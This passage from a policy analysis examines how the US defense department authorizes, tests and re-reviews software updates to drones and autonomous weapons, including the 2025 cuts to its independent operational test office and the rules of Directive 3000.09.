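The applicant must also already hold an ordinary authorization with no findings rated high or very high. So continuous authorization saves time on later updates but doesn't spare a new program its first 6 to 36 months. It has no expiry date, but the department's chief information security officer can revoke it if the team's security declines, and the system can then fall back on its original authorization.

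The pipeline that produces a weapon's software and the weapon that runs it usually have separate authorizations. The criteria give the example of the Forge, which builds software for Navy ships that each have their own authorization. A continuous authorization for the Forge doesn't by itself allow the Navy to install an update on a ship. The Forge and the ship also need agreements on sending software to the ship and results back to the Forge. A drone force would need the same kind of agreement for each type of drone, but could then use it for every release.

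### What has changed since the 2024 guide

DoW's online library still listed the guide as current in July 2026, but the rules around it have changed. In December 2024 the Army issued its own criteria. *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (U.S. Army, 2024) has the Army's chief information officer grant continuous authorization, which the 2022 memo had left to the department's security chief.

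DoW announced a larger change in *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025). According to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, the construct replaces the Risk Management Framework with five phases, starting with design, and ten principles that favor automation and continuous monitoring. The guide, however, requires an applicant to have reached the monitoring step of the framework that the department says it has replaced. Teams can presumably carry over their old authorizations, but the guide doesn't explain how.

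Instruction 8430.01 of September 2026, the most recent addition, requires authorizing officials to accept standard evidence that another part of the department has already produced, so that they don't repeat the assessment. It doesn't cancel the guide.

### One update through the gates

Department of Defense Manual 5000.96, the source of the regression-test schedule described earlier, sets out the checks that a programmer's change goes through before it reaches a fielded weapon. A hypothetical update can show what these checks might catch.

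A drone's guidance keeps losing trucks that drive behind smoke. The developer changes it so that the drone flies on for up to two seconds, predicts where the truck should be by then, and locks on to the vehicle nearest that point. At 54 km/h, a truck covers 30 metres in two seconds, but if the driver brakes hard inside the smoke, the predicted point may be more than ten metres ahead of him. If an ambulance is parked there, the drone will lock on to it instead.

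| Phase | Main checks | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Definition of "done", threats, mission risks, test plans | Program manager |
| Build | Unit tests, regression tests, code scans | Software developer |
| Test | Functional, integration and regression tests; first operational assessment | Contractor's or government's test team; operational testers for the assessment |
| Deliver | Load, user acceptance and regression tests; second operational assessment | Contractor's or government's test team; operational testers for the assessment |
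| Deploy | Operational test, interoperability certification | Operational testers, with a joint interoperability command |
| Operate | Monitoring, assessment of value to users | Operators; program manager and users |

In the planning phase, the program manager defines when the work is finished. Suppose she writes that the drone must find the truck again in nine runs out of ten after smoke hides it for two seconds. The operational testers support her in this phase, and one may ask what the drone does in the tenth run. If nobody asks, the definition will not cover whether the drone mistakes another vehicle for the truck.

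The developer then builds the update and runs the regression tests, with support from the operational test community and the live-fire test community, which examines whether a weapon survives attack and how well it destroys its targets. The update passes, but the stored tests all show a single truck in clear air because they date from before anybody thought about smoke.

Regression tests run twice more before deployment. If the contractor owns the pipeline, the contractor's testers run them with support from the operational testers. If the government owns it, a government test team runs them. Repeating the stored tests can't reveal the problem with the ambulance, because none of them contains a second vehicle. The operational testers would help most here if they could add their own scenes. Under the manual, they can comment on the contractor's test plans, but they join the developers' daily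 work only "as resources allow".

The operational assessments are more likely to find the fault, because the manual calls for realistic missions with trained users. The drone may well turn toward the wrong vehicle if the testers drive several through smoke, but the fault won't appear if they use a single truck because the range has no others.

The manual requires some testing of every release, with suitable mission scenarios in a representative environment, but each program decides in its own test strategy how often to run each kind of test. Operational testers run a separate, independent test only when the data from development is insufficient. They may decide that the smoke update needs one, or that the developer's data is good enough, particularly if the next release is due in a week.

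The manual is less clear about who approves the update. In one passage, the product owner, who sets the team's priorities, decides whether a release moves on from testing. In another, the development lead decides that, and the program manager decides whether to deploy the release to users. Each program has to settle this in its test strategy. All three have reasons to want the release to go out, although the program manager is also accountable if the weapon fails.

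### The software acquisition pathway

DoW now wants programs to buy all their software through the software acquisition pathway, which DoD's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) established. *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), describes joint teams of officials and contractors who deliver working software in small steps, starting with what users need most. These teams field a first useful set of features and then improve it.

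The pathway suits a drone force much better than a contract for one finished product in five years. It also gives users a formal role, since each program signs an agreement that commits users to take part and later assesses whether the software has been worth having. But crews mostly notice what helps or hinders their own missions. They would probably rate the smoke update highly because it lets them hit trucks they used to lose, and they might never find out about an ambulance struck after the video link dropped.

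### Instruction 8430.01

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, took effect on 8 September 2026. It covers almost all the department's software, including software embedded in weapons, but leaves out research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use.

The instruction requires all software on the department's networks and systems to have machine-readable evidence of its components, build integrity and security before it can operate. For the smoke update, a computer could confirm that the release contains the listed components, came unaltered from the approved pipeline and passed its security scans. This evidence would not show which vehicle the drone will choose. A longer list of requirements includes "software safety", beside encryption and error handling, but sets no standard for how safe the software must be.

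The instruction calls for an "integrated and continuous" approach to testing, in which one event can supply data for both developmental and operational tests. On the same ten flights through smoke, engineers could measure the tracking error while operational testers watch how the crew uses the new feature. The two groups would still evaluate the data separately. Sharing flights this way is a real benefit to a force that can fly only 20.

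Manual 5000.96 describes control gates as mandatory checks, while the department's new instruction tells teams to treat testing as continuous activity, "not final gates". The two are compatible if a gate uses results that the team has been collecting throughout. But a program manager in a hurry could quote the instruction against a tester who was relying on the manual.

### Automated results and telemetry as operational evidence

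Operational testers must now accept validated automated results, security scans, performance data and telemetry (data that systems send back from the field) "as test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity". This could mean that testers must accept such data when it is realistic enough, or that they must treat it as realistic enough once somebody has validated it. The first reading makes more sense, because the instruction keeps the existing rules on operational testing in force. But the instruction doesn't define "sufficient", so testers and developers may disagree over what is sufficient for each release.

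The smoke update shows why the definition matters. Suppose crews fly it 400 times in a month and the telemetry shows no attack on a wrong vehicle. By the formula for clean trials, the rate of such attacks would be below 0.75% with 95% confidence. But suppose only eight of those flights involved smoke with a second vehicle nearby. For the situation that the update changed, the evidence is then eight clean trials, and the upper limit is

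$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 31\%$$

A dashboard showing 400 successful flights would not show that the updated software can lock on to a different vehicle after smoke, unless somebody had set it to count flights through smoke. Telemetry from the update is also available only after crews have flown it in combat. Before its release, the only telemetry came from the previous version, which couldn't switch vehicles this way. Telemetry helps find faults early and build better regression tests, but it can't justify the first flight of a changed behavior.

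### AI-written code and retrained models

The instruction's section on AI mainly covers AI as a tool for writing software. Developers remain accountable for code that an AI system writes, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. AI-written tests need review too. If a coding assistant writes code based on a wrong interpretation of the task, its tests could contain the same error, and the faulty code would pass.

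Human review could work well on the smoke update. The change may be only ten lines long, and one of them selects the nearest vehicle. A reviewer who knows what roads near the front look like might stop at that line and ask whether that vehicle could be an ambulance, but one who knows only the programming language probably wouldn't. The instruction doesn't specify which kind of reviewer a program needs.

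It is unclear whether retraining a recognition model counts as an AI-generated change. The instruction defines software as programs and the recorded information needed to produce them, which doesn't obviously include a file of weights. Even if the rule applies, human review would achieve little because reviewers can't read weights the way they read code.

For AI-enabled functions such as target recognition, the instruction instead requires a program to define measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in operation. This requirement comes closest to providing evidence about a weapon's behavior. But the program chooses the benchmark. If it chose average accuracy, the retrained model from the earlier example would pass despite its 50 negative flips. A benchmark that limited such flips, or set a separate limit for mistaking tractors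 for tanks, would also meet the requirement and would protect farmers much better.

### Security approval and evidence about behavior

An authorization to operate covers a drone's security, which is separate from whether it chooses the right targets. A drone with a valid authorization can attack an ambulance even though nobody has broken into it and all its components are approved, while a drone that always chooses the right target may fail its security assessment because its radio software has a known weakness. The Department of Defense's manual states that the Risk Management Framework does not replace the manual's own procedures for operational testing.

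After release, continuous authorization depends on monitoring that raises alarms for events such as an intrusion or a newly discovered weakness. If a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle while its software is working correctly, none of these alarms goes off, so the authorization continues and the next update goes out on schedule.

Revalidating an autonomous weapon still requires secure software. An enemy who can alter the guidance software can choose the drone's targets, and no test of the original version would reveal the change. A signed build also shows that the version on the drone is the one the testers flew. The published Ukrainian success rates do not show whether the drones ran the tested version.

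Each service's independent operational test agency has to supply most of the evidence about how a release behaves, and the program manager then decides whether to deploy it. The Pentagon's operational test office, which has since lost much of its staff, oversees the programs on its list. Directive 3000.09 adds a separate review for some autonomous weapons, but Instruction 8430.01 doesn't cite the directive. Neither the manual nor the instruction requires an official to certify for each release that the weapon will attack only what it should.

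Neither document gives testers a deadline in days. Under the manual, test reports should keep pace with development, and pipelines should share their results in near real time. Weekly releases therefore seem to require weekly reports, but neither document covers what happens if the testers need three weeks. Because the testers' findings inform the program manager's decision, she may be able to deploy before receiving all of them.

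The security rules require an outside penetration test every year, but the rules on behavior set no minimum number of trials and no maximum rate of attacks on wrong targets. A program could require 20 new trials of the abort function after each update, or 300, and comply with both sets of rules.

A single number for the whole department is arguably a bad idea, since the same rules cover payroll systems and missiles. The number fits better in each program's test strategy, where the manual already requires decision criteria. For the drone, the strategy could require 59 trials without an error, each with a second vehicle in view, whenever an update affects the choice of target. That would show with 95% confidence that the drone picks the wrong vehicle less than 5% of the time. Most of these trials could be simulated and finished overnight, with a few flights to check the simulator. The program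 would have to write down the number before a release was waiting, because it is much easier to argue for 20 trials when crews are asking for the update.

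## Rapid fielding routes and the cuts to independent operational testing

Program managers have wide freedom in testing software updates, but much less over the first operational test of a major weapon. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program must complete an initial operational test before it goes beyond low-rate initial production, the phase in which the manufacturer sets up its production line and builds a limited number of weapons, partly to supply the test.

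The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has to approve the test plan in writing before the test starts. Afterward, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department can't make its final decision on full production until Congress has that report. An assessment based only on simulation or paperwork doesn't count as the operational test.

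The law doesn't require the weapon to pass. If the Director reported that it was ineffective, the department could still start full production the next day, although Congress would know and could cut the money. The law also doesn't stop troops from using the weapon early. If the department sends it into operational use before the full-production decision, the Director must submit the report "as soon as practicable", which may be after the weapon has been used in combat.

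A program also passes this gate only once, so re-testing after later software updates depends mainly on the department's own instructions, which it can rewrite without asking Congress.

### What makes the tester independent

A program manager's career may suffer if her weapon is late, so she has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. The U.S. Code makes the Director and the office's staff independent of her and every other official responsible for buying weapons. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director can take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, see any relevant record in the department, and send observers to any operational test. The program still pays for its own testing, but the Director can refuse to approve an underfunded test plan.

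Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The M16 was also an early example of a change making old test results unreliable. The Army tested the rifle with one gunpowder, then switched to another that made it fire faster and left more residue. The switch contributed to the rifle's jams in combat.

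### Routes that shorten or postpone the test

Urgent capability acquisition is for needs that commanders report from a current or expected conflict. The department aims to field something within two years, and sometimes within days. Testers still carry out an operational assessment, a short check of what the weapon can and can't do, and the official who decides on deployment hears about known deficiencies. But these don't automatically block deployment, and a senior official can waive testing rules in writing if they would delay the purchase too much.

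Fielding equipment despite its deficiencies makes sense when troops are dying without it. An armor kit that can't stop the largest bombs is still better than no armor. The argument is weaker for software that chooses targets, because its deficiencies can endanger people who would have been safe without the weapon.

The middle tier of acquisition gives a program up to five years to develop a prototype that troops can use, or to produce and field a design that already works. These programs don't need a waiver from the production gate, because it applies to major defense acquisition programs and GAO treats the middle tier as a separate category. The armed service in charge can still run its own operational test, and DOT&E gets involved if it puts the program on its oversight list. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that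 DOT&E had listed 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts as of February 2026, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand this oversight.

DOT&E's staff told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, though GAO's summary names no program that has done so. The law seems to offer a remedy, because the Director may designate a program as major for the purposes of operational testing. The Director would then have to approve its test plan and report on the tests before full production could begin. But a prototype may never reach a formal decision on full production, and the Director needs enough staff to examine it.

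In a memorandum of 10 July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved decisions about small drones much further down the chain of command by letting units commanded by colonels and Navy captains buy and test them. He also wanted the services to treat these drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of as aircraft. A small drone costs far too little to be a major program, so the production gate never applied to it. But now the commander who wants the drone may also buy it and judge the trial. That commander has good reason to care whether the drone works, because the unit's own soldiers will fly it, but is less likely to find out how it behaves near another unit's drones.

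### The May 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of DOT&E. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. The office had 94 people before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It also ended all contractor support, including that of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the office's test data.

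The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Losing 48 people can't save that much, so most of the savings presumably come from contracts and other spending.

Other counts make the cut look larger because they compare authorized posts instead of people at work. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, citing GAO, reports a drop from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 89 posts for May 2025, so the 126 must include posts that the breakdown leaves out.

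| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had restored nearly all its cyber posts, but only 5 of its 19 land warfare posts and 6 of its 14 air warfare posts.

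DOT&E also shortened its oversight list from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 92. In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counts 99 removals, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle. The two figures would agree if the office had added seven programs in the same period. GAO found that several factors contributed to the removals, so the staff cuts may not explain all of them. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programs for each authorized civilian in January 2026, up from 2.1 or 3.0 in May 2025, depending on whether the right number of posts is 126 or 89.

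The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. An expert on ship defense who inherits a drone program may not think to ask what the drone does when a second vehicle comes into view. When the contractor's work ended, staff also lost access to test data for about two months, and losing secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. However, GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

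Much of this evidence comes from DOT&E staff, who may want the staffing cuts reversed. Military Times reported no confirmed case of a defective weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. But the staff warned of shortfalls that nobody would document, and those would be hard to find until a weapon failed in use.

### Objections to the cuts

Hegseth's argument has some merit. The services' own test agencies run the operational tests, so DOT&E's review is a second check that adds time. The main objection is that the services' testers can't replace DOT&E. William LaPlante, formerly the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, made this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He thought the Air Force's test center might lack the "clout" to get a problem fixed, whereas the press and Congress pay attention to DOT&E's annual report.

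Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during the first Trump administration, told USNI News that he doubted 30 people could do everything the law requires, especially the annual report. CBS News repeated his comment. The 2024 report was almost 500 pages long. The office still published a report for 2025, in which it sharply criticized the F-35.

Congress also objected to the cuts. Section 904 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argues that the department isn't requesting enough, and that by May 2026 it had given no justification for the cuts. As of June, DOT&E was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

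Testing can become faster without becoming less independent. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including bringing testers in earlier and testing in repeated small steps. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren's office, the department had carried out none of the recommendations by August 2026. Bringing testers in early would probably save time, because developers can fix faults more easily before the design settles. But it requires more testers at the start of each program, and DOT&E has far fewer than it used to.

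### The removal of the annual reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into a profile of American weaknesses.

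That is a reasonable concern about current weapons. A published finding that a drone loses targets behind smoke would help an adversary hide from it. The concern is a weaker reason to remove a 2005 report about software that left service long ago. Removing reports also weakens the influence that LaPlante described, because the press can no longer read and cover them.

Removing the reports does not clearly break the law. Title 10 requires the Director to send Congress an unclassified version of the report if the main one is restricted, but its section on the annual report doesn't expressly require publication. Warren's office argues that Congress always intended the public to see the report. POGO has archived the removed reports online, so the restriction mostly affects future findings.

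### Buying by competition under Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new four-star command for drones and other autonomous systems. In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". They gave no date for the start of operational testing.

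A competition is an improvement on buying from brochures because it can test rival drones against the same targets on the same day, so a company can't claim a high success rate from trials that only it has seen. But the winner's results tend to overstate how good it is.

Suppose ten companies enter drones that all have a true hit rate of 60%, and each drone makes ten attacks. A given drone has about a 17% chance of scoring at least eight hits by luck. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

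$$1-(1-0.167)^{10} \approx 84\%$$

The department would then probably buy a drone that seemed to hit its target 80% of the time but is no better than the nine it rejected. It can cheaply avoid this mistake by having the winner make another ten or 20 attacks and estimating its hit rate from those alone. If the company has updated the software since the competition, the new attacks also show how the new version performs.

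A score based on hits leaves out other important behavior, such as which of two vehicles a drone picks or how it reacts to a rival's drone overhead. Companies will work on whatever the department scores, so the organizers should score wrong targets as well as hits. Combat shows how drones perform against a real enemy, but failures are easier to miss there, as in Ukraine.

The project also puts testing closer to the people who want the weapons. According to an article in the National Law Review, the organization to watch for development and developmental testing is the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, an office Hegseth created in mid-2026. For operational testing, it is Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, which also handles training and deployment. The task force has some distance from the program because it doesn't develop the drones. But testers who must also deploy drones on schedule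 are under pressure to approve them, and Congress made DOT&E independent to remove that pressure.

### The proposed command and its own test authority

Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize a similar command, the US Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line, career fields and operational test authority. The command's powers to buy weapons would be more limited than those Hegseth wants, according to the article in the National Law Review.

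A command with its own testers could specialize in autonomous weapons, keep a permanent set of simulated opponents, and test drones from different services together. Joint tests would help them study how the drones interact, which no single program has much reason to do. The idea also has some precedent, since the services already have their own test agencies.

The main question is whom the testers would report to. If they report to the official who buys the drones, that official would see bad results first and be embarrassed by them. Reporting directly to the commander would be better, although the commander will also want drones quickly. DOT&E could still send observers under its existing powers, unless Congress exempted the command, but with 45 civilian posts to cover all the department's weapons, it couldn't send them often.

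Neither command existed at the start of December 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that West and Strasiser had issued a schedule on 30 November. They planned to consult Congress on the command's special authorities by the end of December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. None of the reported milestones concerns testing.

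Section 917 was still a Senate proposal in October, and the November schedule doesn't show that it had passed. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress didn't act, Hegseth could delegate his existing authorities. Vincent wrote that a new command needs authorization in law. According to the National Law Review article, however, the president can create one and notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and buying powers may still require legislation. So the command could exist before its powers, including its authority over testing, were settled.

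### What a few days of testing would have cost

The Ukrainian TFL-1 guidance module gives a rough idea of what forces gain and lose by fielding first. It hit its target in all ten early launches, then succeeded in about half of its first 20 combat uses. Suppose that, before using it in combat, the Nemesis brigade had made five test launches with its own crews, against jamming like the enemy's. If the true success rate under those conditions was 50%, the chance of five hits in a row was about 3%, so one or two days of testing would almost certainly have shown that the ten early hits were misleading.

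Finding out why the module failed would have taken longer. Twenty launches at four a day take five days, and the crews would have flown without the module in the meantime. CSIS puts the success rate without autonomous guidance at around 10–20%. If the brigade had used 20 modules in those five days, it would have had about ten successes with them and three without, so the delay would have meant about seven fewer successes. The two success rates may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough that fielding the module early was probably right.

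This calculation treats all ten failures as harmless misses, even if one is a drone that loses track of its truck and hits a passing bus. On a range, testers could park an empty bus near the truck and see which one the drone hits. The brigade could have flown those launches while its crews were already using the module in areas without civilians, so the test need not have delayed fielding.

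## When a changed weapon must be reviewed again

A force that fields a weapon early and keeps improving it will soon be using software that didn't exist when officials approved the weapon. At one update every two weeks, the force ships 26 versions a year, more than senior officials and lawyers can study. They need a rule for identifying material changes, the ones large enough to require a new review or test. The rule must cover dangerous changes without making crews wait weeks for a corrected menu label, because crews who face such delays may start installing updates without telling anyone.

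Three updates to an imaginary drone help compare such rules. Once launched, the drone searches an area the operator has chosen and attacks the tanks it finds there without further human approval. The radio update moves the drone's control link to a different frequency band. The retraining update trains its recognition model on new pictures of camouflaged tanks without changing the list of targets. The launcher update adds truck-mounted rocket launchers to that list.

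### Testing after a change under Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required a regression test after any software change to a weapon that had completed its initial operational test. The test had to identify any new operating states and confirm that the change hadn't degraded critical safety features, such as the abort function.

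An operating state describes what the weapon is doing, such as searching, tracking or attacking. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which. The smoke update in the earlier example would have changed both the states and the matrix. Before the update, a drone that lost track of its truck could only go back to searching. The update let it enter a new state, predicting, and go from there to tracking a different vehicle. A tester who compared the old and new matrices would have seen this change, even without having thought about ambulances. The 2012 directive required testing of each new or revised state, and DOT&E could order a new operational test of the whole weapon if the matrix had changed.

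The method works less well for the retraining update, because the drone has the same states before and after it. If the new model labels a tractor as a tank, the drone goes from searching to tracking to attacking, which the matrix already allowed. Retraining changes only which pictures trigger that sequence. The directive's definition of an operating state is loose enough that a tester could include the model's scores, but then almost every picture would produce a new state and the list would be useless.

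The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), no longer uses the term "regression test". It requires the "best-available" methods for checking that critical safety features still work. Testers must still identify new operating states and "other relevant changes", which could include a retrained model's new errors. But they must do extra testing of a new state only "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). This lets testers skip unnecessary trials, but it relies on an office that has lost about half its civilian posts.

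These testing rules apply to every acquisition pathway, so a program can't avoid them by using the middle-tier pathway. The rules on later changes begin "after" the initial operational test, so they are less clear for a weapon that never has one. A small drone that a colonel buys for one unit may never have one. The armed services must still test any changes appropriately under their general duties, but the directive doesn't explain what that means for such a drone.

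The 2023 directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon or its environment that call for more testing. If the enemy starts covering tanks with metal cages, a drone that attacks them may need new tests even though its software is the same. How well programs will do this monitoring is unclear. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and other tools, and that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the officials may not have planned that far ahead.

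### When senior officials must look again

Testers provide evidence about a changed weapon, but someone must also decide whether the original approval still holds. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the directive exempts it. The 2012 directive had no separate rule for modified versions of a weapon that had already passed this review.

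The 2023 version requires a new review if the modified weapon differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and if that difference puts it outside what the officials approved.

Whether an update needs a new review therefore depends largely on how the officials worded their approval. Suppose they approved a drone that "attacks tanks in open country, using a camera and a recognition model". The retraining update stays within that scope, while the launcher update clearly doesn't. If they instead approved "the recognition model in version 4.2", the retraining update may also need a new review. The radio update probably wouldn't need one under either wording, but it would still need a test to show that the abort command gets through on the new band.

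The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters most for retraining, because retraining can change a model's answers without changing its code or the structure of the network. The two models in the earlier example gave different answers on at least 12% of the pictures. The answers are a better test of whether the algorithm has changed than the code is, since they affect people near the drone, though a developer could argue that the same code and structure mean the same algorithm. An internal working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the armed service or agency responsible for it asks.

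The timing rules also fit software badly. For most programs, formal development begins after a preliminary design review. A two-week update may never have such a review, so it is unclear when officials should give the first of their two approvals. The same directive also requires evidence, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The two requirements are compatible if the original approval leaves room for corrections.

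Many of the drones in the war in Ukraine would be exempt from senior review. A drone with the TFL-1 module, for example, is semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions because its pilot chooses the target. An update to a similar American drone would require senior review only if it made the drone autonomous, such as by adding a mode in which the software chose the target.

The definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do. The smoke update is intended to find the operator's truck again, so the drone would arguably remain semi-autonomous even though it sometimes locks on to an ambulance. The 2012 directive was stricter in this case. It required unmanned semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage a target that an operator hadn't already selected. The policy section of the 2023 version doesn't repeat that rule.

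The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not allow that waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits this exception from its waiver clause, but another part requires legal reviews of modified weapons, so the legal review is probably still mandatory.

### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required an annual review after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has done so, so the rules described above are the 2023 ones.

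The memorandum doesn't say when a modified weapon needs another review, but it requires the government to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The rule is mainly meant to control suppliers, but it would also help with revalidation. If a company could retrain the drone's model and install it overnight, nobody in the government would know there was anything to review. But the memorandum doesn't define a material modification, so a company might decide for itself that a retrained model isn't one.

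The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The definitions may matter more than the paragraph on modifications, because if the new version defined autonomous weapons more narrowly, the imaginary drone might not need senior review at all. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the current definitions and warns that people don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

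Other Pentagon documents suggest that more weapons could eventually need this review. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### The counter-drone memorandum

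On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of weapons that bring down drones. Directive 3000.09 already exempts many of these weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised guns that protect staffed bases from sudden drone attacks and jammers that affect only equipment. The memorandum shortens the safety and legal reviews, which are among the main checks that remain for these exempt weapons.

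The department's announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a new limit on repeat safety reviews. If a weapon has already passed a review in the same configuration and for the same use case, the services may repeat that review only after a material change that creates a new risk. This makes sense when two services buy the same weapon. If the Army has reviewed an interceptor for defending a desert base, the Air Force gains little from spending months on the same questions. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under the memorandum, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, will store hazard assessments and approved safety measures for others to use.

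The rule is harder to apply to software updates because the announcement doesn't specify whether "configuration" includes the exact code and model weights. If it does, every update creates a new configuration and the ban on repeat reviews doesn't apply. If it means only the hardware, an update reopens the review only when somebody decides that the update is material and creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's summary omits "configuration" and mentions only the same system and use case, which would allow far more software changes without review.

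The condition about new risk is also nearly circular. Only testing can show whether a retrained model creates new risks, and those tests are a large part of the safety review the rule is meant to avoid. A service could solve this by treating every retrained model as a possible new risk until it passes a fixed set of tests, but the rule would then save time only on paperwork.

When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Time limits suit software because they require another review. But if the software is updated every two weeks, a 90-day approval would cover about six versions, so it should also specify the version it covers or list the changes it allows.

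The memorandum treats delay as an operational risk, which is right in principle because a base without a working counter-drone weapon is in danger during the review. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh this danger against the risk of using the weapon. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and if officials don't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. None of the published summaries mentions a signed explanation for approving a request. An official who is unsure about a retrained model therefore has a reason to approve it. Asking officials to sign one sentence about the main remaining risk of each approval would add very little work.

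Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, that tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The reported corrections concern lawyers and don't change the rule on material changes. The September version had a deputy general counsel help coordinate fielding reviews and receive completed legal reviews. The corrected copy removes that role and sends the reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The lawyer who passes them on therefore now works for the task force, which wants the weapons fielded quickly. The effect may be small, since other lawyers have already finished the reviews when the adviser receives them.

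Those lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the information they need. If updates come every two weeks, that leaves four days for everything else, unless the legal review runs alongside testing. If the lawyers need test results for a retrained model, the ten days won't start until the testers are done.

### Legal reviews and Article 36

Lawyers review weapons because some are illegal however carefully troops use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States isn't, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

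A software update can't change the answers to some questions in a legal review, such as whether a warhead contains a banned chemical. Other answers depend on how the weapon performs. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if troops can't direct it at a specific military target. Lawyers can't decide whether that is true of the imaginary drone without knowing how often it mistakes tractors for tanks, and the retraining update changes that rate.

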